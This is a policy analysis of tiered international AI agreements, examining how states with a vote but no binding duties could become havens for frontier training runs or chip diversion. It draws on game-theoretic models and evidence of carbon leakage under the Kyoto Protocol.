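# Free-riding and havens when some states have a say in AI rules but no binding duties

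## States with a say in AI rules but no duties under them

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. People almost everywhere use the models or live with their effects. Governments that want international rules for these models have to decide who makes the rules and who has to follow them. Some proposals have a tiered design, in which every state takes part in discussing or voting on the rules but only the states with the most advanced capabilities take on obligations.

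A state has *voice* when it holds a seat, a speaking right or a vote in the body that discusses or sets the rules. It has a *binding duty* when it has a legal obligation whose breach carries a stated consequence. A pledge or declaration of principles doesn't count, even if the state has signed it. The *lower tier* is the group of states with voice and few or no binding duties.

Suppose a hundred states sign an agreement on AI training. All hundred sit in an assembly that adopts rules by a two-thirds vote. Five of them are home to developers that can train a frontier model, and only those five take on duties: each must make developers on its territory test new models for dangerous capabilities and report every large training run in advance. A state that fails to do so loses the right to buy advanced chips from the other members. The remaining ninety-five promise to cooperate in good faith.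 They could pass a rule against the votes of all five. (The five would hardly sign without a veto, but leave that aside.)

Suppose a developer in one of the five finds the testing slow. It sets up a subsidiary in one of the ninety-five, rents a data centre there and trains its next model in it. This doesn't break the agreement, because the developer's home state kept its promise about its own territory and the state with the data centre had promised nothing. That state may even have voted for strict testing, and it had a reason to, since a stricter rule for the five makes sites elsewhere more valuable. Extending the duty to developers from the five wherever they train would remove the advantage of using a subsidiary, but a company could still escape the duty by moving its headquarters.

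The other ninety-four lower-tier states in this example are *free-riding*, meaning they benefit from the safety that others' restraint produces without sharing the burden. That may or may not be unfair, given that most have no frontier developer to restrain, but the others' restraint continues despite it. The state with the data centre is a *haven*, a jurisdiction that attracts an activity because its rules or enforcement are weaker. The training that moves there instead of stopping is *leakage*, and enough of it would make the agreement ineffective.

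### Why give a vote to states that owe nothing

The case for giving many states a say in AI rules is that AI affects their people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including over half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Binding duties could cover fewer states, because most countries have no frontier training runs to report but would still need officials to administer a reporting obligation.

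Giving every state a vote is also meant to address a fear that Tshilidzi Marwala raises in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026). Marwala fears a world in which one group of countries and companies controls the technology and another follows rules it had no part in setting. Two advisory bodies already offer a limited voice, though neither makes rules. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues includes nominees from Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

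The European Parliament came close to proposing a tiered system in November 2026, when it voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. That model has two classes of member, but the heavier duties fall on the states without nuclear weapons. They accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers have a much vaguer duty to negotiate disarmament. An AI agreement that copied this model closely would put the heaviest duties on the lower tier.

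Marwala also warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move development somewhere with fewer restrictions instead of stopping. He compares them to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, but he names no developer that has moved. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims the reverse, that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He concedes in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so he too is arguing largely by analogy. Both claims can be true, because companies want to sell where the customers are, and those places tend to have rules, but they don't need customers in the place where they train their models.

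### What frontier training needs

Developers train models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. They link thousands of these chips in a *cluster*, a set of machines in one or more data centres connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one computer. The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold in California's law on frontier developers is 10²⁶.

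Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 would take nine or ten months, and 1,000 would take about eight years. A country that wants to host frontier training therefore needs tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them.

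FLOP thresholds are convenient because a regulator can check them before a model exists, but they are only a proxy for danger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computing power used while a model produces its answers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an earlier rule that relied on a poor proxy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a system that didn't break this rule because its missiles came down before completing a full orbit.

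A developer doesn't need to own any of this hardware. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, and customers can use them from another country through *remote access*. When the training run ends, the developer can copy home the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. So a state needs to serve as a training haven only for as long as the run takes.

### Three kinds of haven

1. *A place to train frontier models.* A developer from an upper-tier state runs its training on lower-tier soil to avoid a safety duty, such as a test, a report or a pause that its own government has ordered. It brings the money and the engineers. The host supplies land, power and the absence of a rule.
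2. *A place to host computing power for others.* An operator in a lower-tier state rents out chips to customers who may never set foot there. What the customer avoids depends on who it is: a firm whose country cannot buy the chips gets round an export ban, and a developer from the upper tier gets round a reporting rule that would have applied to a cloud company at home. The operator, for its part, avoids know-your-customer checks, the checks that a provider makes on who its customers are and who owns them.
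3. *A route for chips.* Buyers in a country that may not import advanced chips obtain them through traders elsewhere, who order the chips as if for themselves and send them on. This is *diversion*. The buyers and traders avoid an export licence. The country in between needs no data centre at all, only a freight address and customs officers who don't look hard.

People in that list are evading two different things, chip denials and safety duties. In a denial, a supplier state (one whose law controls the export of advanced chips or the machines that make them) decides that certain buyers may not have computing capacity, whatever they would do with it. A safety duty applies to conduct, whoever owns the chips. A Chinese laboratory that rents denied chips in a third country may test its model carefully and still evade the denial. If an American laboratory in the same building uses properly licensed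 chips, it may skip every test without breaking an export rule.

Denying chips and requiring safety tests create very different incentives. A denial takes away the chips altogether, so a buyer may pay a great deal to get round it. Testing and reporting add some cost and delay to a run that the developer can still carry out. Proof that smugglers move chips through a country is therefore weak evidence that developers would move there to escape testing. A remedy for smuggling also doesn't automatically stop developers from avoiding safety duties. The United States rule of November 2026 on chip shipments to five countries exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and those are among the companies that a safety agreement would most need to cover.

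Hosting involves both sorts of evasion, and international rules may add most there. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas on four considerations: effects across borders, regulatory arbitrage (placing an activity in one jurisdiction to avoid another's rules), uneven governing capacity, and the need for systems to work together. It finds strong benefits in international oversight of compute providers and lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. These findings are structured judgements about incentives and don't measure how much activity would move.

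### Where law can reach a chip

Nvidia might design a chip in California and have it made in a Taiwanese factory. A cloud company registered in Singapore could then buy it and install it in Malaysia, and a developer in another country could rent it. Governments can exert control over that chip through its maker, its owner or operator, its location, or its user.

Supplier states exert control through the *maker*. They can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it, and the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. This control works best before delivery, because a supplier state can threaten to withhold future chips but can't easily switch off those already running.

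The *owner or operator* is subject to the laws of the state where it has its seat. That state can require records, customer checks and reports of unusually large rentals, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. It loses this power once the company sells the chips or moves its seat to another state.

*Location* gives control to the host state, the state where the data centre stands. Only its officials can enter the building or cut the power. Under a tiered design, the host state may have no duty to allow inspections, and other governments can then only ask or bargain for them.

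The *user* falls under the law of its home state and of any market where it wants to sell the resulting model. Users are hard to identify, though. In June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* That order concerned models, but a cloud company renting out chips would have the same trouble identifying its users.

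A host state with no duties leaves a gap at one of these points, location. Whether it becomes a haven depends on how well the rules work at the other three. For example, a developer whose home government regulates it wherever it trains its models gains little by training them in such a state.

### International commitments in December 2026

No tiered AI treaty is in force, and almost everything that governments have agreed on AI is voluntary. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority of them non-binding. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles create no legal obligations, as the news site AlgeriaTech notes. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023, consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct and a reporting framework that companies may use or ignore (World Economic Forum,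 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 49 jurisdictions that have endorsed the code.

The United Arab Emirates shows how much say a state can gain in AI rules without taking on binding duties. It belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group and signed two further AI declarations in November 2026, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports with approval.

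The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the law journal eucrim. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union. Even in force, the convention would have a limited effect. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for general use, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, and a frontier training run is largely research of that kind.

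Duties with consequences come instead from California's law, the EU AI Act and export controls on chips. Biometric Update contrasts the first two with a voluntary federal process in the United States.

The autumn of 2026 brought a run of new agreements, none of which alters this:

- In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It was a call, with no rules attached.
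- In October the White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as voluntary.
- In November six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, by the count in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised some independent testing and early warnings of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* confirms that the text is non-binding. The United States and China have not signed.
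- The same month the United States and nine partners, including Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its subject is the security of AI supply chains and its reported machinery is a set of working groups (News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). It bears on who gets the technology, and hardly at all on how anyone trains a model.

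Washington and Beijing have also dealt with each other directly, agreeing in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but it comes from an aggregator and needs confirming. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the same gathering Trump said the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and won't allow it.

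## What models of free-riding and relocation predict

A training run will move to a haven only if a state wants to host it and a developer wants to move it there. Each choice depends on whether the gains exceed the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The dollar figures for both choices are illustrative.

### The host state's choice

A state acting in its own interest will host a run if

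R > s × H + q × F

*R* is the income from hosting, including taxes, rent and anything else the developer offers. *H* is the expected extra harm to the world from the run escaping the rules, and *s* is the share of that harm that falls on the host. *F* is the penalty that other states might impose, and *q* is the probability that they do.

Suppose a state with 0.2% of world output hosts a developer that skips the safety tests, adding a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm *H* is then $10 billion. If the damage falls in proportion to output, the host's share is $20 million. The host gains from any fee above that, although other countries bear the remaining $9.98 billion. If the developer offers $100 million, other states can deter the host only with an expected penalty of more than $80 million, such as a 10% chance of losing over $800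 million in trade.

Economists apply the same reasoning to carbon emissions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) shows that a country acting alone would choose a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide times its share of world output. On average, countries bear less than 10% of worldwide climate damage. If a ton emitted in the United States does $25 of damage, about $21 of that falls on other countries. For a small state's emissions, nearly all of the damage falls on others.

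The argument is weaker when the harm could kill everyone. A state of 10 million people that values each life at $1 million has $10 trillion to lose, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times the fee. Even a selfish government would refuse unless it put the added risk below 1 in 100,000. But governments disagree about such risks, and a developer needs only one host, so it can go to whichever of roughly 190 governments worries least.

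A state may also reason that if it refuses a run, a neighbour will take it. If so, refusing prevents no harm, and almost any fee is worth taking. Competition between hosts would then push the fee down, so havens might earn little from the risk they allow.

A vote on the rules doesn't directly change any of the terms, since a state can vote for strict testing and then host an untested run. Having a say could still change them indirectly. Officials who take part in the discussions may decide the danger is greater than they had assumed, and the other members could suspend the seat of a state that hosts prohibited runs. But a lower tier with enough votes could also block penalties against hosts, which would lower *q*. The net effect might go either way, and losing a seat probably wouldn't outweigh a $100 million fee.

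### The developer's choice

A developer will leave if

G − M > p × L

*G* is what it saves by escaping the rule and *M* is the cost of moving. *L* is what it would lose if governments punished it, and *p* is the probability that they do.

Suppose a safety rule delays a model by 60 days, each day of delay costs the developer $20 million, and compliance costs another $50 million. Escaping the rule is then worth $1.25 billion. Moving the training run costs $0.3 billion, so the developer gains $0.95 billion if nobody punishes it. If governments respond by cutting off its chip supply or closing their markets to it, it loses $20 billion. The developer is therefore better off staying if it puts the chance of punishment above 0.95 ÷ 20, or 4.75%.

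The result depends heavily on how burdensome the rule is and how large the penalty is. The other cases in the table keep the same daily cost of delay, compliance cost and moving cost:

| Delay under the rule | Loss if punished | Net gain from leaving unpunished | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $20bn | −$0.05bn | none needed, since moving costs more than it saves |
| 60 days | $20bn | $0.95bn | 4.75% |
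| 60 days | $2bn | $0.95bn | 47.5% |
| 1 year | $20bn | $7.05bn | about 35% |

Governments can punish an offshore run only if they detect it and then choose to act. If they would detect half of all offshore runs, the developer in the 60-day case is deterred only if it believes they would act on at least 9.5% of those they detect. Enforcement can therefore be fairly unreliable and still work, provided developers believe that governments will sometimes go through with it. But the government best placed to punish a leading developer is often its own, and it would be damaging one of its most valuable companies. Doubling the penalty to $40 billion halves the break-even probability, but this doesn't help if governments become less than half as willing to impose it.

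The loss from delay is the hardest number to estimate. A 60-day wait matters less if every rival waits too, and much more if one has already relocated.

The threat to cut off supply also works badly against a company that already cannot legally buy advanced chips. Governments would have to threaten its access to markets instead, or act against whoever rents it the chips.

### How companies and governments respond to each other

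Both inequalities take the rules as fixed. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe a game in which governments and companies keep reacting to each other. It has three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, it usually starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and information.
2. Companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule. Evasion here means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to sell to customers in the original country.
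3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

Evading rules is expensive for a company that depends on large physical assets, but a company that sells a digital product can often serve its customers from anywhere. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence. European users could search the results, but European copyright law did not reach the scanning. Training an AI model abroad and selling access to it at home would follow the same pattern. Training needs a data centre, which is a large physical asset, but the developer can rent one.

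Lancieri and colleagues give the CLOUD Act of 2018 as an example of the third step. A court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give American investigators emails stored in Europe, and Congress responded by requiring American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

Lancieri and colleagues argue that a company can change another government's incentives by sharing the profits of evasion with a state that keeps its rules light. They treat this as a form of *regulatory capture*, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Their main example is Ireland, where technology companies brought jobs and exports, which encouraged the government to cut taxes and regulation further. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

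Without any penalties, the developer in the 60-day case could pay up to $950 million to escape the rule, and the small state would accept anything above $20 million, which leaves $930 million for them to share. Governments can prevent the deal by making the two parties' expected penalties total more than that. They could place all of the penalties on the developer, without any treaty duty on the small state.

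Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to extend their laws. They attach no numbers to their game, so it shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Rules might stay local and differ between countries, governments might harmonise them, companies might adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere, or the world might split into separate markets. For AI they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments care so much about leading in the technology.

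Extending a law abroad can also leave gaps. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside Europe whose systems affect the European market, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It's unclear whether that copyright law applies to training outside the EU, and Lancieri and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason for companies to train there.

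The state with lighter rules could also be a large one in the upper tier. In an article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that the United States may have invited companies to move there when it rescinded several federal AI safety measures in January 2025. Duties for lower-tier states would not address such a haven.

### Why few states join demanding agreements

One government can extend its own laws on its own, but a treaty needs many governments to keep cooperating. Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members must prefer to stay in and keep their promises, given how the others would respond.

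*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models identical countries that each choose whether to cooperate. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets −*c* + *dz*, and each country that doesn't cooperate gets *bz*. The cost of cooperating is *c*, and each cooperating country adds *d* to the payoff of every cooperator and *b* to the payoff of every other country.

One of his examples has five countries, with *c* = 4 and *b* = *d* = 3. A country that cooperates alone gives up 4 to gain 3, so no country does. Two countries that sign a treaty get 2 each, which is better than the 0 they would get if no one cooperated. A third country would get 5 by joining but already gets 6 by staying out, so the treaty stops at two members. The two signatories get 2 each and the three free-riders get 6 each, whereas all five would get 11 each if they all cooperated.

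Barrett also gives an example in which 150 countries can sustain full cooperation. Cooperating costs each country 149 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country. If a single country leaves, the others gain nothing from continuing, so their threat to give up is credible and nobody leaves. But each country gains only 1 from full cooperation. Barrett concludes that nearly every country will cooperate fully only when the total gains are small, which is when the world needs the agreement least. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), also finds that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

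Even when Barrett assumes that every state keeps its promises, cooperation is limited, because a state can avoid an obligation by never accepting it. A tiered design allows this, since its lower-tier states are members but have no more duties than Barrett's non-signatories. An assembly with universal membership could therefore coexist with the free-riding he describes.

His model assumes identical countries, but the states in a tiered AI agreement differ. For a state with no frontier developer, the cost of restraint is mostly the fee it would turn down. If nobody offers a fee, the cost is close to zero and the state has no reason to defect.

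Trade sanctions against outsiders can change the result because they make joining attractive to each state once enough others have joined, as Barrett explains in his 2000 article. A treaty can help states reach that point if its duties begin only when a minimum number have ratified. Oman Observer's *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures* attributes the success of the treaties on ozone and on pollution from ships to this incentive to join when others do.

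Economists disagree about how reliable sanctions are. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Eichner and Pethig (2015) model a threat to embargo free-riders and find that it can be unnecessary, useless or counterproductive, depending on how the countries differ. In some cases the embargo would hold the agreement together, but members would not carry it out. Payments between members can sometimes make them willing to do so.

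Other models predict larger agreements. Diamantoudi (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks*, finds that stable agreements are larger once the model includes trade between countries. The economist David McEvoy finds that costly enforcement makes agreements worthwhile in fewer situations, but that those that do form have more members. These results make it risky to apply Barrett's small membership numbers to AI, but they don't remove the need for some way to deter free-riding.

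### How large a penalty has to be

Nordhaus tries to measure the penalty in more detail by modelling a climate club. Members keep a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divides the world into 15 regions and uses data on their output, emissions and trade. Each region joins only if that raises its income, after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. He then looks for clubs that no group of regions would want to leave or enlarge.

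Without a tariff, no region joins. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brings in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff leaves some regions out.

His example for the United States shows why a small tariff can work. With a $25 carbon price and no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside a club of rich countries, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Members gain both by taxing outsiders' goods and by avoiding the tariff themselves.

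Nordhaus also tested the Kyoto Protocol, a tiered climate treaty from 1997 that set binding emission limits only for industrialised countries. In his simulations, a coalition of those countries without penalties always collapsed. That is a bad sign for an AI agreement that binds a few states and punishes nobody, although the result depends on his assumption that governments care only about national income.

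The penalty needed to keep states in an AI agreement would depend on the rule. In Nordhaus's club, the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same, so a higher carbon price needs a larger penalty. A short testing requirement for frontier models is like a low carbon price, and a long pause is like a high one. A threat that keeps states in an agreement on testing might therefore be far too weak to keep them in an agreement to pause.

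Chip denials also differ from tariffs in who bears the cost. Nordhaus's tariffs are credible because, at the low rates he considers, they benefit the countries that impose them. He contrasts them with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise prices for Europeans. A supplier that refuses to sell chips loses a sale, so chip denials are closer to the energy sanctions, unless chips are so scarce that another buyer takes the order. Supplier states may hesitate to deny chips to a haven that is also a large customer.

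Several of his other assumptions favour the club. He rules out retaliation by non-members and payments between members, and he assumes that governments first change trade law to allow the tariffs. He also accepts a lower tier, since he would excuse low-income countries until they reach middle income. That exemption would not cover every likely host of AI training, because the United Arab Emirates, for instance, is rich.

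### When one project could be enough

Carbon emissions add up, so an agreement that covers only some states still brings some of the benefit. If a haven produces 1% of the world's emissions, the other 99% are still worth cutting. AI accidents might be different, because a single system could in principle cause a worldwide catastrophe.

Free-riding by one state does the most damage when a single unrestrained project is very likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten companies each run an unsafe project, and each project has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%. An agreement that stops nine of them lowers it to 1%, which removes most of the risk even though one project continues. If each project has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.9%, and stopping nine only lowers it to 50%.

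The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds roughly that view. It proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. If so, one careless project in a state outside the agreement could cancel out every member's restraint. MIRI adds that a partial agreement slows the most cautious developers while reckless ones continue, so a reckless project is more likely to build superintelligence first.

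It also lists ways in which outsiders cause trouble without building superintelligence themselves:

- Members have to pay to monitor them, which discourages others from joining, especially small states.
- Members can secretly move research to them, and the suspicion of this damages trust.
- Researchers can move there. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful would matter.
- A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may rush to do so. Other states may sabotage the project, or give up on the agreement and race as well.
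- Outsiders can keep improving chips and algorithms, which reduces the size of the cluster that a dangerous project needs.
- Companies there can undercut companies that bear safety costs, and companies on both sides then lobby their governments against joining.
- Outsiders may develop a model more capable than any available in member states, which makes even using the model more dangerous.

Secret research and the movement of researchers are the problems most relevant to a lower tier, because a state can host either without a frontier company of its own. It needs only a data centre to host secret research, or a willingness to issue visas to host researchers.

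MIRI nevertheless thinks a partial agreement can work, because few outsiders could obtain the hardware. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory these chips use. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outside state would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

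The narrow chip supply chain is a good reply to the fear that any small state could start its own superintelligence project. It is a weaker reply to the problem of havens, because a foreign developer can bring licensed chips to a state that could never make them. MIRI's plan deals with that by restricting what members' citizens and companies may do anywhere in the world. The supply chain also helps only if the countries that control it agree. If the United States or China stays out, denying chips to small states would not stop one of the most capable AI powers.

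The advantage may also shrink over time. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to make up for its lack of chips, but says that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. Lancieri and colleagues expected the chip shortage to ease and data to become the more important constraint. If they are right, the threat of losing their chip supply would deter developers less than in the $20 billion example.

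### What the models leave out

Barrett and Nordhaus model states but not companies. This omission matters more for AI than for carbon, because a government can tax most emissions on its territory, while an AI developer can train elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues include companies but give no way to estimate how many would relocate.

Real developers also have reasons to stay that are hard to quantify. Their staff may refuse to move, a foreign data centre may have less reliable power, and they may fear that a host government would steal the model's weights. Remote access removes most of the staffing problem but not the risk of theft. Governments may also turn down a lucrative training run to please an ally, or accept an unprofitable one for prestige.

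Nordhaus considers a single period, while an AI agreement would have to last as training costs fall and suppliers change. He also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he notes would raise different problems. For example, if disaster struck once total emissions passed some limit, a coalition might survive one country leaving but not several.

None of these models includes states that help set a rule but aren't bound by it. Nordhaus comes closest when he asks which carbon price each region would prefer if a ton of emissions did $25 of damage. The preferred prices range from $9 for South Africa to $40 for the Middle East, and regions where cutting emissions is expensive tend to prefer low prices. A lower-tier state bears no direct cost from a stricter AI rule, so it has little reason to want a moderate one. If its votes helped lengthen the testing delay from 60 days to a year, developers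 would need to expect about a 35% chance of punishment, up from 4.75%, to prefer staying.

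## Havens under climate, ozone, tax and shipping rules

Governments have decades of experience with rules that bind some states less than others, covering greenhouse gases, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, company profits and ships. The climate case is the closest to a tiered AI agreement, because countries without emission limits were full members of the body that ran the treaty.

### The Kyoto Protocol

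Article 3 of the Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) obliges the industrialised countries on a list known as Annex I to keep their emissions within fixed amounts. The aim was to cut their combined total to at least 5% below its 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Article 10 lists general tasks for every member, such as compiling an inventory of its emissions, but adds no new commitments for members outside Annex I. China, India and Brazil therefore had no cap.

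Countries without emissions caps still had a full say under the Kyoto Protocol. Article 13 leaves decisions to a meeting of all the parties, who settle how countries measure emissions, how much credit they get for managing soils and forests, and what to do when a review finds a problem. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they work by consensus, and India, which had no cap, could hold up a decision on European forests as easily as Germany could.

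The capped countries could still block changes to their own caps, because Article 21 requires the affected country's written consent. The five states in the earlier example of a hundred had no such veto.

Developing countries used their say to stay off the list of countries with emission caps. In 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention, most of them developing countries, launched the Kyoto negotiations with the Berlin Mandate, which ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The list soon looked odd. South Korea and Israel had no cap, while Romania, 99th of 227 countries by income per person, had one (Aichele and Felbermayr 2011, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*). An AI agreement that named the states with binding duties could go out of date faster, because a state with money can acquire a large computing cluster in a few years.

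The Kyoto Protocol also gave uncapped countries a way to profit from the caps. Under Article 12, a capped country could pay for a project that reduced emissions in an uncapped one and count the reduction toward its own cap. Both sides had a reason to exaggerate the reduction, because the buyer wanted credits and the host wanted investment and had no cap of its own to meet. Article 12 therefore requires independent bodies to certify that each reduction is real and wouldn't have happened without the project.

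### How much carbon leaked

Suppose a German steelmaker has to pay for its emissions and a competitor in a country without an emissions cap doesn't. German customers buy more foreign steel, and the resulting increase in emissions abroad offsets part of the cut in Germany. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 25%, a cut of 100 tonnes in Germany reduces global emissions by only 75 tonnes.

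Aichele and Felbermayr looked for this effect in trade data for 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They estimated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that each country sold to each of the others, including emissions from the electricity and materials used to make them. They then examined how those amounts changed when a country ratified a binding cap.

Countries chose whether to accept caps, which complicates the comparison. A country with plenty of hydropower might find a cap easy to accept and might also trade differently from its neighbours. Aichele and Felbermayr controlled for everything that affected each country in a given year and for every fixed feature of each pair of countries. They estimate the effect from differences between a country's trade with capped partners and its trade with uncapped ones.

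They find that a capped country's imports from an uncapped country carried about 8% more carbon than they would have without the cap, and were about 3% more carbon-intensive. Eight of the 12 industries showed a clear increase in imported carbon, ranging from 8% to 24%, with the largest increases in industries such as basic metals and paper. Imported carbon fell in textiles and leather.

The 8% figure depends a good deal on the method, though all the estimates point in the same direction. When Aichele and Felbermayr used changes from one year to the next, they got 2%, which they treat as a lower bound. Leaving out China and the former communist countries gave 3%, and comparing averages for 1997–2000 with averages for 2004–2007 gave 10%. The data also stop in 2007, a year before the caps took effect, so the study measures the response to ratification and early climate policies, not to the caps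 themselves.

The 8% figure is also not a leakage rate, which compares the rise in imported carbon with the cut in emissions at home. If the carbon dioxide embodied in a country's imports from uncapped countries rose from 100 million to 108 million tonnes, the leakage rate would be 5% with a cut of 160 million tonnes at home and 80% with a cut of only 10 million. Aichele and Felbermayr say they can't make this conversion because they have no reliable estimate of the cuts at home.

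*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* estimates how much the Kyoto Protocol's caps cut emissions. It uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept caps, in order to separate the effect of a cap from the reasons for accepting one. The paper found that Kyoto reduced emissions inside capped countries by about 7%, but it found no reduction in their carbon footprints, the emissions caused by what their people and firms consume and invest. In a working-paper version, the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by 17 percentage points. This looks like very heavy leakage, although failing to detect a fall in footprints doesn't show that there was none. The method also assumes that joining the court had no other connection with emissions.

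Later research on a broader range of climate policies tends to find lower rates. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, studied manufacturing for the OECD. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, examined cement and steel plants. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which companies buy and sell permits to emit.

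| Source | Evidence | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Trade of 49 countries in 14 manufacturing industries, 2000–2020 | Median 3%, average 14% |
| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* | Cement and steel plants | About 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulations in 25 modelling studies | Average 27%, range −8% to 90% |

A negative leakage rate means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, for example because cleaner technology spread. Hemmerlé and colleagues' average is far above their median because a few combinations of country and industry have heavy leakage, especially those involving basic metals or small open economies.

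In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, widening participation to cover another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. Charges on carbon-intensive imports and similar measures lowered it by about 9 points but didn't eliminate it. In one model, leakage through trade was 28% if the European Union acted alone and 3% if China joined. Bringing in one major host can evidently reduce leakage more than bringing in dozens of minor ones.

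Chen and colleagues also reviewed studies of how companies responded. They found no significant effect on international trade in goods, perhaps because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits for most of the period studied. But they found that companies shifted new investment to places outside the schemes, and some of the studies report a stronger effect in industries that can move easily or need less capital. Investment shifted even under China's pilot schemes, where permits averaged only about $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, however, companies also cut emissions at sites their local schemes didn't cover.

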